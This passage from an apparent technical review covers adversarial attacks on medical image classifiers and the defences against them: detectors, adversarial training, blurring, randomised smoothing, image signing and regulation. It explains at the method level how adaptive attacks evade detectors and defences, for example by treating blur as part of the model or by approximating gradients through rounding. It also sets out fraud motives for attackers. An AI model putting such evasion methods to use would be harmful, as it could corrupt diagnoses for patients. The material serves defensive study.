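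An ordinary attack that moves an image's features in a fixed direction can produce a combination that no real patient has, although it could in principle move a diseased film into the middle of the healthy ones. Real healthy films differ from diseased ones in many features at once, including some that the last layer barely uses, and the attack isn't designed to change those. It can also overshoot, because PGD keeps altering the image after the answer has changed. Yao's plots of chest X-ray features show the attacked images well outside the clean group. On small everyday photographs, doubling ε from 8/256 to 16/256 raised the AUROC of a kernel density detector from 0.76 to 0.88, which is consistent with larger alterations pushing the features further out.

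Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proved a related result for an attacker who could change the features directly. Under fairly general limits on the size of the change, the most efficient change follows the difference between the two classes' weights. Any sideways movement uses up some of the allowed change without bringing the wrong answer closer, but it may still help an attacker who also wants the input to look normal.

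### One more condition for the attacker

An attacker who knows about the detector still has to raise the loss while staying within ε, but with one more condition:

D(x + δ) < τ

D is the detector's suspicion score for the altered image x + δ, and τ is its alarm threshold. Requiring D to stay below τ rules out some perturbations that would have fooled the classifier. The detector protects the hospital only if this requirement rules out all of them, and catching the ones PGD finds is not evidence that it does. In Ma's experiment, the attackers had no reason to keep D low.

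An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Yao and colleagues found that perturbations of at most 1/256 could evade the medical detectors they tested, even though the attacker didn't know which detector was in use. Most AUROCs fell from about 1 to below 0.8.

Outside medicine, attackers who take a detector into account have repeatedly evaded it. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) reports a detector that caught about 98% of ordinary adversarial examples, but an attack designed with the detector in mind succeeded on 67% of images. The paper presents this as progress because earlier detectors had failed almost completely in such tests. NIST notes that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten of those earlier detectors. Some detectors can also fail against an attacker who isn't trying to avoid them. *On the Limitation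 of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) reports that detection using local intrinsic dimensionality was ineffective on digits and small photographs when the perturbations came from a different network.

Could a better detector end this? Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that it would be about as great an achievement as building a classifier that resists attack in the first place. Suppose a classifier with a detector is reliable up to ε, meaning that it gets the original image right without flagging it and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right answer or raises an alarm. Tramèr shows how to turn this into a classifier that needs no alarm and gives the right answer for every change up to ε/2:

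1. Run the classifier and its detector on the image. If there is no alarm, keep the answer.
2. If there is an alarm, search all the images within ε/2 of this one for an image that doesn't set it off, and use the answer for that image.

The search must find an image that doesn't set off the alarm, because the original is one and lies within ε/2 of the altered image. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector is reliable at that distance, so if the image raises no alarm, the model's answer for it must be right.

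Nobody could run this search in practice on a deep network, but the theorem is useful for checking claims. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. For example, one detector's results on small photographs implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy at 10/255, when the best available had 59%. Most of the detectors' designers had tested them only against fixed attacks. Tramèr left out papers that reported only a single AUROC, as Ma and colleagues do, because an AUROC alone gives no useful limit on the errors.

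Under the theorem, a detector may cope with changes twice as large as a classifier can, which could matter to a hospital. NIST's summary, that detection is as difficult as building a defence, leaves out this factor of two. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector achieved 37% at 8/255. The theorem doesn't cover patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a distance in the sense the proof requires.

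### The October 2026 detector

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) describes a detection method that needs no extra training. The method runs the classifier on an image, adds faint random noise and runs it again. The score should barely change if the image is genuine, but if someone has altered it, the noise should disrupt the alteration and move the score back towards the correct answer. The method repeats this eight times and takes the median, so that one unlucky sample of noise doesn't distort the result.

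The suggested alarm threshold is two standard deviations of the score changes seen on clean images. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 5% of clean images would exceed it. In the experiments, about 3% did.

The researchers tested three networks on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, using four gradient-based attacks. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of altered images at a false alarm rate of 3.0%. The 99.8% in the abstract is the best result from 36 combinations of network, image type and attack, and the worst was 81.7%. These figures exclude failed attacks and images that the classifier had misread before the attack. When the researchers counted all 624 chest X-rays for one network, detection was 86.1%. Excluding failed attacks is reasonable, since they do little harm. But the researchers apparently chose the strength of the noise using the same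 images on which they report the results.

In their conclusion, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim the "inability to craft an adaptive attack" against their method, but they report no attempt to craft one. Earlier, they argue only that an attack resistant to noise is difficult to create, and they concede that patches would be harder for their method to detect, though easier for a person to see.

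The attacks they did test were also unusually easy for this kind of detector to catch. Each iterated attack stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed, leaving the image just past the decision threshold, where a little noise can easily change the answer back. An attack that continued past that point might give a more stable wrong answer. For example, most of Han's altered heart tracings still fooled the network despite added smoothed noise.

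Noise doesn't necessarily undo a perturbation, as the logistic classifier shows. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the strength that worked best overall in the experiments, would typically move the altered film's probability of disease up or down by 1.6 percentage points and the unaltered film's by 1.0. These shifts are so similar that the detector would be almost useless. Its success on deep networks must come from the way their slopes change near the altered image, and nobody has shown that this makes every successful perturbation detectable.

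Tramèr's check doesn't establish whether the reported detection rates are correct. For one chest X-ray network, the rates under PGD imply a classifier with at least 90% accuracy against changes of a little over one grey level, if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Such accuracy isn't implausible, since Rodriguez and colleagues got 82% against changes of about ten grey levels with adversarial training. The claim still needs a direct test by people trying to defeat the detector.

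A very similar method has already had such a test. Roth and colleagues also added noise and watched how the scores moved, with thresholds set for about 1% false alarms. They reported detecting 99% of attacks on everyday photographs, and claimed that even an attacker who knew about the method couldn't evade it. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) then described adversarial examples that cut detection to below 2.2%. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska don't cite either paper. Building noise into the classifier's answer can support a proven guarantee, but NIST notes that such guarantees cover only some inputs, and only changes up to a limited size.

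### Ten altered images in a million

Suppose a hospital network processes a million images and ten of them have been altered. (The ten is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real number.) A detector that catches 98% of altered images raises 9.8 true alarms on average. If it also flags 1% of the 999,990 genuine images, it raises about 10,000 false ones. The probability that a flagged image really has been altered is

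9.8 / (9.8 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The table repeats the calculation for the average rates of the October 2026 detector and for two much stricter detectors, on the generous assumption that they would still catch 98%.

| Altered images caught | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.8% | 3% | 9.5 | 30,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
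| 98% | 1% | 9.8 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 98% | 0.1% | 9.8 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 98% | 0.001% | 9.8 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about one in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below that would take about 300,000 genuine images, even if it raised no false alarms on any of them. The largest of Ma's test sets had 2,129 images, so even a detector that raised no false alarms there could have a true rate of 0.14%, or 140 in 100,000.

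How much false alarms matter depends on what the hospital does when an alarm goes off. If a radiologist simply reads the image without the classifier's help, 10,000 false alarms would mean extra readings for 1% of the images, which many hospitals could probably manage. If each alarm starts a security investigation, staff would have to investigate about a thousand unaltered images for every altered one, and would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

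These figures assume that the attacker ignores the detector. If an adaptive attack cut detection to 2%, as happened with the earlier noise-based method, the hospital would catch an average of 0.2 of the ten altered images and still have 10,000 false alarms.

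## What protects a classifier, and what does the protection cost?

Adversarial training is the best-tested protection against evasion attacks. In medical experiments, it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 13 percentage points and restores only part of the accuracy an attack would remove. Blurring or otherwise cleaning the input has smaller drawbacks but restores less accuracy, and several defences that looked strong have failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Hospitals can also sign images cryptographically at the scanner, which reveals any later change but not one already present when the image was recorded.

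### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst altered version of each image. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write this as a minimum over the weights of an average of maxima:

minimise over θ: average over all (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

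The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from earlier, which developers usually solve approximately with PGD. For each small batch of images, the computer keeps the weights fixed and searches for damaging perturbations. It then keeps those perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly despite them. The next batch needs new perturbations because the changed weights have different weak points. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

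In the earlier logistic classifier, the worst perturbation lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, a drop of 1.97 when ε is one grey level. Adversarial training therefore works like ordinary training with a penalty of ε per unit of weight. Suppose a pixel is on average one grey level brighter in diseased films than in healthy ones. Ordinary training can use that difference, and thousands of such pixels together may separate the two groups well. But an attacker who can change each pixel by one grey level can reverse the difference, so adversarial training pushes the pixel's weight towards zero. A pixel that differs by ten levels can keep its weight, because a one-level change can't reverse its difference. The defended classifier loses whatever accuracy the faint differences gave it.

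Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested whether deep networks also rely on such faint patterns. They altered each training image in five collections of small medical images by up to 4/255, so that a trained network gave it a randomly chosen wrong label, and then relabelled the image with that label. To a person, the result would look like the original collection with its labels scrambled. A new network trained on it still reached a balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers in each class) of 59.2% on unaltered tissue images, where guessing would get 11%, and 81.6% on unaltered chest X-rays, where guessing would get 50%. It could have learned the real classes only from the faint patterns that the attack had changed.

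Adversarial training discourages networks from using these patterns. When Mouton's group used it, balanced accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2 to 12 points. It dropped from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue images and from 82.9% to 72.6% on cross-sectional retinal scans.

Adversarial training may benefit hospitals even if nobody attacks them. On images with ordinary faults such as blur, noise and poor contrast, it raised balanced accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% for tissue and from 27.7% to 60.9% for the retinal scans, though it didn't help with pneumonia. The faults were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues note that they didn't try adding similar faults to the ordinary training images, which would take less computation than adversarial training.

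### The survey benchmark

The benchmark in a survey that Dong's group first posted in 2023 compares several versions of adversarial training under the same conditions, on 1,200 retinal photographs in four grades of disease and 2,750 photographs of three kinds of skin lesion. The table gives accuracy for ordinary training and for the standard form of adversarial training with PGD.

| Images and network | Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 |
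|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 50.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Retina, ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 46.7% | 45.8% | 28.3% |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 60.0% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 52.0% | 47.9% | 20.9% |
| Retina, Wide-ResNet | Ordinary | 63.7% | Not reported | 0% |
| Retina, Wide-ResNet | Adversarial | 57.9% | Not reported | 41.5% |
| Skin, Wide-ResNet | Ordinary | 69.6% | Not reported | 0% |
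| Skin, Wide-ResNet | Adversarial | 62.4% | Not reported | 31.8% |

The adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept nearly all of its accuracy against changes of one grey level. Against changes of eight grey levels, it did about as well as guessing on retinal photographs (guessing gets 25% right when there are four equally common grades) and worse than guessing on skin images. The larger Wide-ResNet did better in both respects.

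All of these classifiers were weak even without an attack, which makes the benchmark hard to apply to a clinical product and makes some defences look better than they are. On the two-class version of the retinal task, a variant called MART had the best accuracy of any method at 8/255, 49.2%. But it scored only 55.0% on unaltered photographs, compared with 71.3% for ordinary training. A program that ignored the image and always gave the more common answer would score at least 50%, with or without an attack.

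The ranking of the variants also changes with the network. One called HAT had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on retinal photographs with the Wide-ResNet (43.9%) and with a small MobileNetV2 (27.5%). With ResNet-18, which lies between them in size, its accuracy was 1.7%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 240 test photographs, so the training settings probably suited some networks better than others.

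Dong and colleagues report how adversarial training affected a chest X-ray classifier's AUROC across 14 diseases. On unaltered films, the network trained at 8/255 scored 0.71, the same as one with ordinary training. Under a PGD attack at 1/255, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.23 for the undefended network. Its score fell to 0.53, close to chance, at 4/255 and to 0.36 at 8/255, which means it ranked diseased films below healthy ones more often than not. Training at 4/255 gave an AUROC of 0.74 on unaltered films, slightly better than no defence. Dong's group thinks the faint perturbations acted as extra training data, which is plausible for a network that had seen only 8,000 films.

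The benchmark also measured how much protection secret weights add. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 44.6% accurate on retinal photographs when the 8/255 perturbations were made using a different network, only two points below its accuracy on unaltered photographs. When the attacker could query the model and see its scores, accuracy fell to 29.2%, almost as low as when the attacker knew all the weights.

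### Results since the benchmark

Later experiments found higher accuracy under attack. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, Mouton's adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy, while undefended ones kept at most 0.04%. Dong's ResNet-18 kept about 35% on both tasks at the same ε. Mouton's group used several newer training techniques, such as averaging the weights during training and stopping when accuracy on attacked validation images no longer improved. But Mouton's images were only 32 by 32 pixels, which gives an attacker fewer pixels to change. The tasks were also different, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better training.

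Adversarial training may now reduce accuracy less in large pretrained models. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) describes adversarial training of a model that answers multiple-choice questions about medical images. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.4% to 92.8%, and from 94.3% to 91.5% in a version that writes out its reasoning first. These losses are smaller than those on most of Mouton's tasks, although answering multiple-choice questions differs from reading films unprompted.

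Other studies measured their gains against smaller perturbations or against attacks similar to those used in training. These gains include Joel's recovery of up to 73.2 points for MRI and Ghaffari Laleh's near-complete recovery on kidney slides. A defended classifier's accuracy is informative only alongside the ε and the attack used to test it.

### Images redrawn by a diffusion model

Adversarial training with PGD prepares a classifier for small changes to individual pixels. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* describes an attack with no limit on pixel changes. The attack uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can redraw an image according to a text description.

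The attack compresses the original X-ray into a shorter list of numbers, adds noise to the list and has the diffusion model remove the noise. The description "chest X-ray image of t pathology" guides the removal, where t is an invented word whose meaning the attacker can adjust. The attacker computes how changing the numbers that represent the description would change the classifier's answer, adjusts those numbers to make the answer wrong, and repeats. The attack doesn't change the diffusion model or the classifier. PGD can leave speckle that no scanner would produce, whereas the diffusion model tends to produce structures and textures like those in its training images.

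The researchers tried several defences on a network that scores 15 chest findings. Its AUROC on unaltered films was 0.799.

| Defence | AUROC under PGD | AUROC under the diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.444 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.533 | 0.465 |
| Adversarial training, 50% altered images | 0.577 | 0.494 |
| Adversarial training, 75% altered images | 0.599 | 0.536 |

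When three quarters of the training examples were adversarial, the classifier recovered about a quarter of the AUROC it had lost to the diffusion attack. That left a loss of 0.263 and an AUROC of 0.536, barely better than chance. The table of defences has no figures for unaltered films, so it is unclear how the retraining affected performance on them.

These results probably understate what adversarial training can do. The researchers generated altered images, added them to the training set and retrained the classifier. In the minimum over maxima, the computer instead searches for new perturbations every time the weights change. This difference may explain why the defence also recovered only a third of the loss from ordinary PGD.

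Incorrect labels may also have affected the results. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of redrawn images in a test of one disease, but for only 73.8% in the test of several. In the other 26%, the redrawing may have changed what the image showed. If so, training a classifier to give the original answer teaches it a mistake, and counting its changed answer as an error overstates the attack's success.

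The results also do not establish that diffusion attacks are stronger than pixel attacks. PGD with full knowledge of one tested network lowered its AUROC for one disease only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.745, while other researchers have lowered the AUROC of similar classifiers to zero with changes of a few grey levels per pixel. This comparison apparently used a weak version of PGD.

### Cleaning the input

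A hospital that has bought a finished model can't always retrain it. It could instead process every image before it reaches the model, to try to remove any perturbation. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, tested three ways of doing this.

Their model outlines thyroid nodules rather than classifying images, so they measure success by the Dice score. This is twice the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. Without an attack, the average score on 31 test nodules was 0.76.

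The researchers designed two attacks for ultrasound. One adds speckle, the grainy noise typical of these images, near the edge of the predicted outline. The other disturbs the image's frequencies, the fine and coarse repeating patterns that make up its texture. Both attacks queried the model up to 500 times per image and received only the predicted outline from it. They also measured their progress against the true outline, which a real attacker might not have.

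The first defence averaged the model's answers over five randomly resized and blurred copies of the image. The second applied a fixed blur and then replaced each pixel with the median of its three-by-three neighbourhood. The third altered five copies with noise, shifts and brightness changes, and gave more weight to areas where the answers agreed.

| Condition | Speckle attack, Dice | Loss recovered | Frequency attack, Dice | Loss recovered |
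|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | | 0.65 | |
| Random resizing and blur | 0.55 | 29% | 0.67 | 17% |
| Fixed blur and median | 0.57 | 36% | 0.67 | 21% |
| Weighted vote | 0.55 | 28% | 0.66 | 8% |

The improvements were statistically significant against the speckle attack but not against the frequency attack. Dietrich and McShannon call the frequency result inconclusive, because with 31 images the test had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects as small as those they saw. One possible reason for the difference is that blurring removes isolated grains more easily than a disturbance that resembles normal tissue texture.

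Dietrich and McShannon describe the drop in performance on unattacked images as negligible, since the fixed blur lowered the Dice score only from 0.760 to 0.757. The score barely changed because the model found more of the true nodule (81% instead of 76%) but also included more healthy tissue (24% of the predicted area instead of 19%). Blurring made the outlines larger, which could matter if a doctor uses them to judge whether a nodule has grown.

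For comparison, Dong's group attacked models that outline skin lesions and lungs, using pixel changes of up to 8/255 and full knowledge of the weights. When PGD directly targeted the Dice score, adversarial training restored about 75% of the lost score for skin lesions and 83% for lungs. The images and attacks were different, but these figures suggest that adversarial training protects outlines considerably better than cleaning does.

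Cleaning may also be riskier for classification. Dong and colleagues point out that a diagnosis often depends on only a few pixels of a medical image, so a filter strong enough to remove a perturbation may also remove the signs of disease.

The attacks on the thyroid model were designed without accounting for the cleaning. An attacker who knows about a blur can treat the blur and the classifier as a single model and attack that. For a logistic classifier, the combination is another logistic classifier whose weights are averages of neighbouring weights in the original. Han's attack on heart tracings similarly searched for perturbations that still had an effect after smoothing.

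### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing also runs a classifier on several noisy copies of an image, but it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The smoothed classifier adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, asks the ordinary classifier for an answer, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that for two classes this answer can't change as long as the overall size of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, is below

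R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If p is 0.99, that number is 2.33.

The proof works because two similar images produce many of the same noisy copies. If the classifier labels 99% of one film's copies "disease", it must also label most of a slightly different film's copies "disease". This holds for any perturbation of that size, however the attacker finds it.

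On a film of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 gives a guaranteed radius of R = 0.58. Within that radius, an attacker could change each of 100 pixels by 14 grey levels without changing the answer. If the change is spread over the whole film, the guarantee covers only two thirds of a grey level per pixel. The noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, enough to hide many small findings. Guaranteeing the answer against a change of 4 grey levels (4/255) on every pixel at the same p would take noise with a standard deviation of about 385 grey levels, one and a half times the range from black to white.

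The certificate shows that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. A classifier that called every film healthy would receive a certificate for every film while missing every patient with disease. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which one smoothed system received certificates for at least 98% of chest X-rays and retinal photographs, but its accuracy was exactly 50% on sets with equal numbers of both classes.

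The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because nobody can measure p exactly. Loughzali's group used 100 noisy runs and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 100 runs agree, this shows only that p is above about 0.93, which limits R to one and a half times σ. More runs give a larger R, but the model has to process each image that many times. The certificate guarantees nothing against changes larger than R, and a large patch or a film redrawn by a diffusion model can easily exceed that limit.

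### Medical image tokenizers and adaptive attacks

Loughzali's group tested the certificate as one of six defences for image tokenizers. A tokenizer turns an image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, much as a numbered dictionary could turn a sentence into a list of numbers. A network called the encoder computes many short lists of numbers from the image, and a rounding step replaces each with the nearest code on the fixed list. A classifier can work from the codes directly, or a second network, the decoder, can turn them back into an image for an ordinary classifier.

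The researchers attacked four tokenizers using chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. They scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so an ε of 2/255 is one grey level and 8/255 is four. One attack aimed to cause a wrong diagnosis. Another needed no labels, only the tokenizer's public weights, and pushed the encoder's output values as far as possible past the points where their codes change.

The table gives the AUROC of MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images, under the label-free attack at four grey levels.

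| Defence | Classifier reads the decoded image | Classifier reads the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, no defence | 0.947 | 0.913 |
| Attacked, no defence | 0.697 | 0.104 |
| Noise added to the pixels | 0.889 | 0.828 |
| Noise at the rounding step, with a vote | 0.719 | 0.105 |
| Retrained encoder | 0.720 | 0.125 |
| Retrained decoder | 0.869 | 0.104 |

On these numbers, a developer whose classifier reads decoded images might well choose the retrained decoder, which recovered most of the loss.

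The researchers then designed an adaptive attack for the defended systems. Rounding makes this harder because gradients computed through it vanish, as they can for very confident classifiers. The attack therefore runs the tokenizer normally but computes gradients as if rounding left every number unchanged. These gradients are approximate but good enough to guide the search.

With defences that retrained the encoder, the decoder or both, AUROC on decoded images was between 0.858 and 0.996 under the fixed attacks. Under the adaptive attack, it fell to about zero on three of the four tokenizers. On the fourth, which rounds each number to fixed levels instead of choosing from a learned list, it ranged from 0.014 to 0.781 for retinal and skin images.

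Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the retraining had hidden the gradients without making the systems robust. Their result for the encoder suggests that the first tests may also have been weak partly because the attacker had a different goal, not just because the attacker didn't know about the defence. The retrained encoder kept an average AUROC of at least 0.80 against the kind of attack used in its training, but it did not withstand attacks aimed at the diagnosis. One such attack had also reduced every undefended tokenizer's AUROC on decoded images to 0.013 or less with changes of one grey level.

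The voting defence with the certificate also fell to zero against the attack on the diagnosis. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the defence adds its noise at the rounding step. A guarantee from that noise covers changes to the encoder's numbers, and a faint change to the pixels can change those numbers a lot.

Each test set had 128 images and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so small differences between the defences mean little. The fall from above 0.85 to zero, however, is far too large to be due to chance. Defensive distillation had failed in a similar way long before. It trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, which tends to make the second network's gradients vanish. Dong and colleagues cite a study of brain tumour outlining in which it protected against FGSM better than adversarial training did. Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive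 distillation with a margin-based attack they had designed largely for that purpose.

### Signing images at the scanner

All of these defences are designed to help a model handle an altered image. A hospital can also check whether anyone has altered the image since the scanner produced it. The check requires a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, commonly 256 bits long. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second image with the same string.

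A hash stored next to the image isn't enough, because an attacker who can replace the image can usually replace the hash too. So the scanner signs the hash with a secret key. Before the classifier runs, the hospital's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, includes optional digital signatures of this kind.

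The check works equally well for a perturbation of a third of a grey level, a film redrawn by a diffusion model and an attack not yet invented. It doesn't depend on how unusual an image looks, so a rare disease won't set it off, as can happen with the detectors discussed earlier. The check also leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

Signatures are difficult to use in practice because hospitals change images for good reasons. Compressing an image, converting it from 12 bits to 8 or removing the patient's name from the file can invalidate its signature. The software has to check the signature before each step and sign the result with its own key, and an attacker might steal any of these keys. Older scanners may be unable to sign images.

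A signature also doesn't verify what was in front of the scanner. If someone puts a patch on a patient's skin before a photograph, the camera signs a genuine image of the patch. If an attacker controls the scanner's software and alters the image before it is signed, the signature will still be valid. Signing therefore complements adversarial training, which could in principle prepare a classifier for patches as well.

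### What US and EU rules ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), gives recommendations to companies that want to market medical devices with AI, and lists model evasion among the threats. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* explains model evasion as crafting inputs to deceive a model. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, companies should address this risk when they apply to market a "cyber device", a legal category for certain devices with software that can connect to the internet.

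The draft isn't binding. FDA still marked it "not for implementation" on its web page in July 2026, and has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, behind its main priorities.

FDA's general guidance on device cybersecurity is final. FDA published the current version on 3 February 2026 to help companies meet section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance*. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that section 524B is law but the guidance is only a recommendation. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* includes authenticity and integrity among the security objectives for cyber devices. Signing images serves both objectives, but neither requires a classifier to withstand a perturbation already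 in the image when it arrives.

The text of the European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs. Where appropriate, the protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion" in the article). AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval before sale.

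This duty doesn't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date, which replaces 2 August 2027, applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. It holds for medical devices only while the Act continues to apply to them directly.

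Article 15 does not specify an ε, which attacks to test, or a minimum accuracy under attack, so developers must choose these themselves, as they must under the FDA's draft. The choice of attack can determine the result. Hasan's compressed malaria classifier kept most of its accuracy under FGSM but none under PGD.

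## Could such an attack happen in a hospital, and would a clinician notice?

An evasion attack on a hospital's classifier is possible, but an outsider who wants to harm a hospital or extort money from it has easier methods. The attack makes more sense for someone who already sends images to another organisation's model and earns money from its answers. A doctor probably won't notice a faint perturbation in an image but can still see the disease. If the attacker has removed the disease from the image, the doctor may miss it too.

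### From the scanner to the report

A radiographer takes a patient's chest X-ray, and the scanner stores the image in a file with the patient's details. The file goes to the hospital's image archive, and software passes the image to the classifier. The radiologist then reads the image, with the classifier's answer available, and writes a report for the doctor who ordered it. Many people handle the image legitimately along the way.

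| Stage | Who normally handles the image |
|---|---|
| Capture | The radiographer or photographer, and the engineers who maintain the equipment |
| Storage | The archive's administrators, hospital IT staff and the archive's supplier |
| Classification | The model's developer, or a company that hosts the model |
| Reading | The radiologist and the referring doctor |
| Use outside the hospital | Billing staff, insurers, other hospitals, and companies or regulators involved in a clinical trial |

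Patients could also alter the input at the first stage, when they photograph their own skin for a remote consultation. Chang and colleagues suggest that some might want a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list, or a false negative to avoid the stigma of a diagnosis.

Hospitals can't easily restrict access to records to a few people. Paul Arnold, head of the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *Curiosity is not an excuse* (2026) that staff need fast access because a patient can come into their care at any time. He calls misuse rare but worrying. However, the misuse he describes is looking at records, and someone who is allowed to view an image can't necessarily change it. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers. This shows that outsiders could read the images, but not that they could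 alter one before a classifier received it.

How much harm a wrong answer does depends on what the hospital uses the classifier for. In a trial at five NHS trusts, led by the London hospital trust UCLH (2026), AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read them sooner, and the rest of the patients' care stayed the same. The flags didn't significantly shorten the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis, so an attack that removed a flag might not lengthen it much. But a film sent to the back of a long queue could still wait longer than it would have without AI. The danger is greater if software reports normal-looking films by itself, as the Danish researchers proposed, because a radiologist might never open the film.

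### Who would gain from a wrong answer

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) make the most detailed argument about motives in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*. They start with billing in the United States, where they estimate medical fraud at $250 billion a year. One common practice is upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the patient received. Chang and colleagues mention a case in which US prosecutors charged 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over fraud that cost $1.6 billion.

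Some billing tactics involve no false statement. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Because insurers increasingly screen claims with machine learning, Finlayson (2019) argues in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* that choosing codes for their effect on the software is already a simple adversarial attack. That stretches the term, since the codes are true and insurers may have been wrong to refuse claims for the syndrome.

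The second motive is to get an insurer to approve a procedure. An insurer might pay for an operation only if a classifier confirms the diagnosis from an image, so the clinic that supplies the image would profit from a positive answer. Insurers could have the opposite motive. In their preprint, Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever software confirms diabetic retinopathy, and that adds perturbations to images of mild cases to reduce the number of operations.

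Clinical trials provide the third motive. If a regulator let software measure tumours before and after treatment, a drug company could perturb the later scans so that the tumours seemed to have shrunk. The preprint cites an estimate that the median cancer drug had earned $1.67 billion four years after approval. The company could publish the scans, because people inspecting them would see nothing odd.

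In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objects that the *Science* article mostly treats doctors as the attackers and neglects insurers. He adds that doctors may alter an input to correct a model's mistake, which he calls a workaround. The *Science* article describes one such case, in which a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid words the record so that the insurer's risk model will allow it. A workaround and an attack are technically the same operation and differ only in whether the model's original answer was right, which nobody may know for a borderline mole.

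Slee concludes that checking images for tampering would take away doctors' discretion. But a doctor who secretly alters a record also misinforms the next doctor who reads it. Appealing openly to the insurer avoids that problem, though Slee quotes a suggestion that some insurers count on doctors having no time to appeal.

### A clinic, an insurer and a mole

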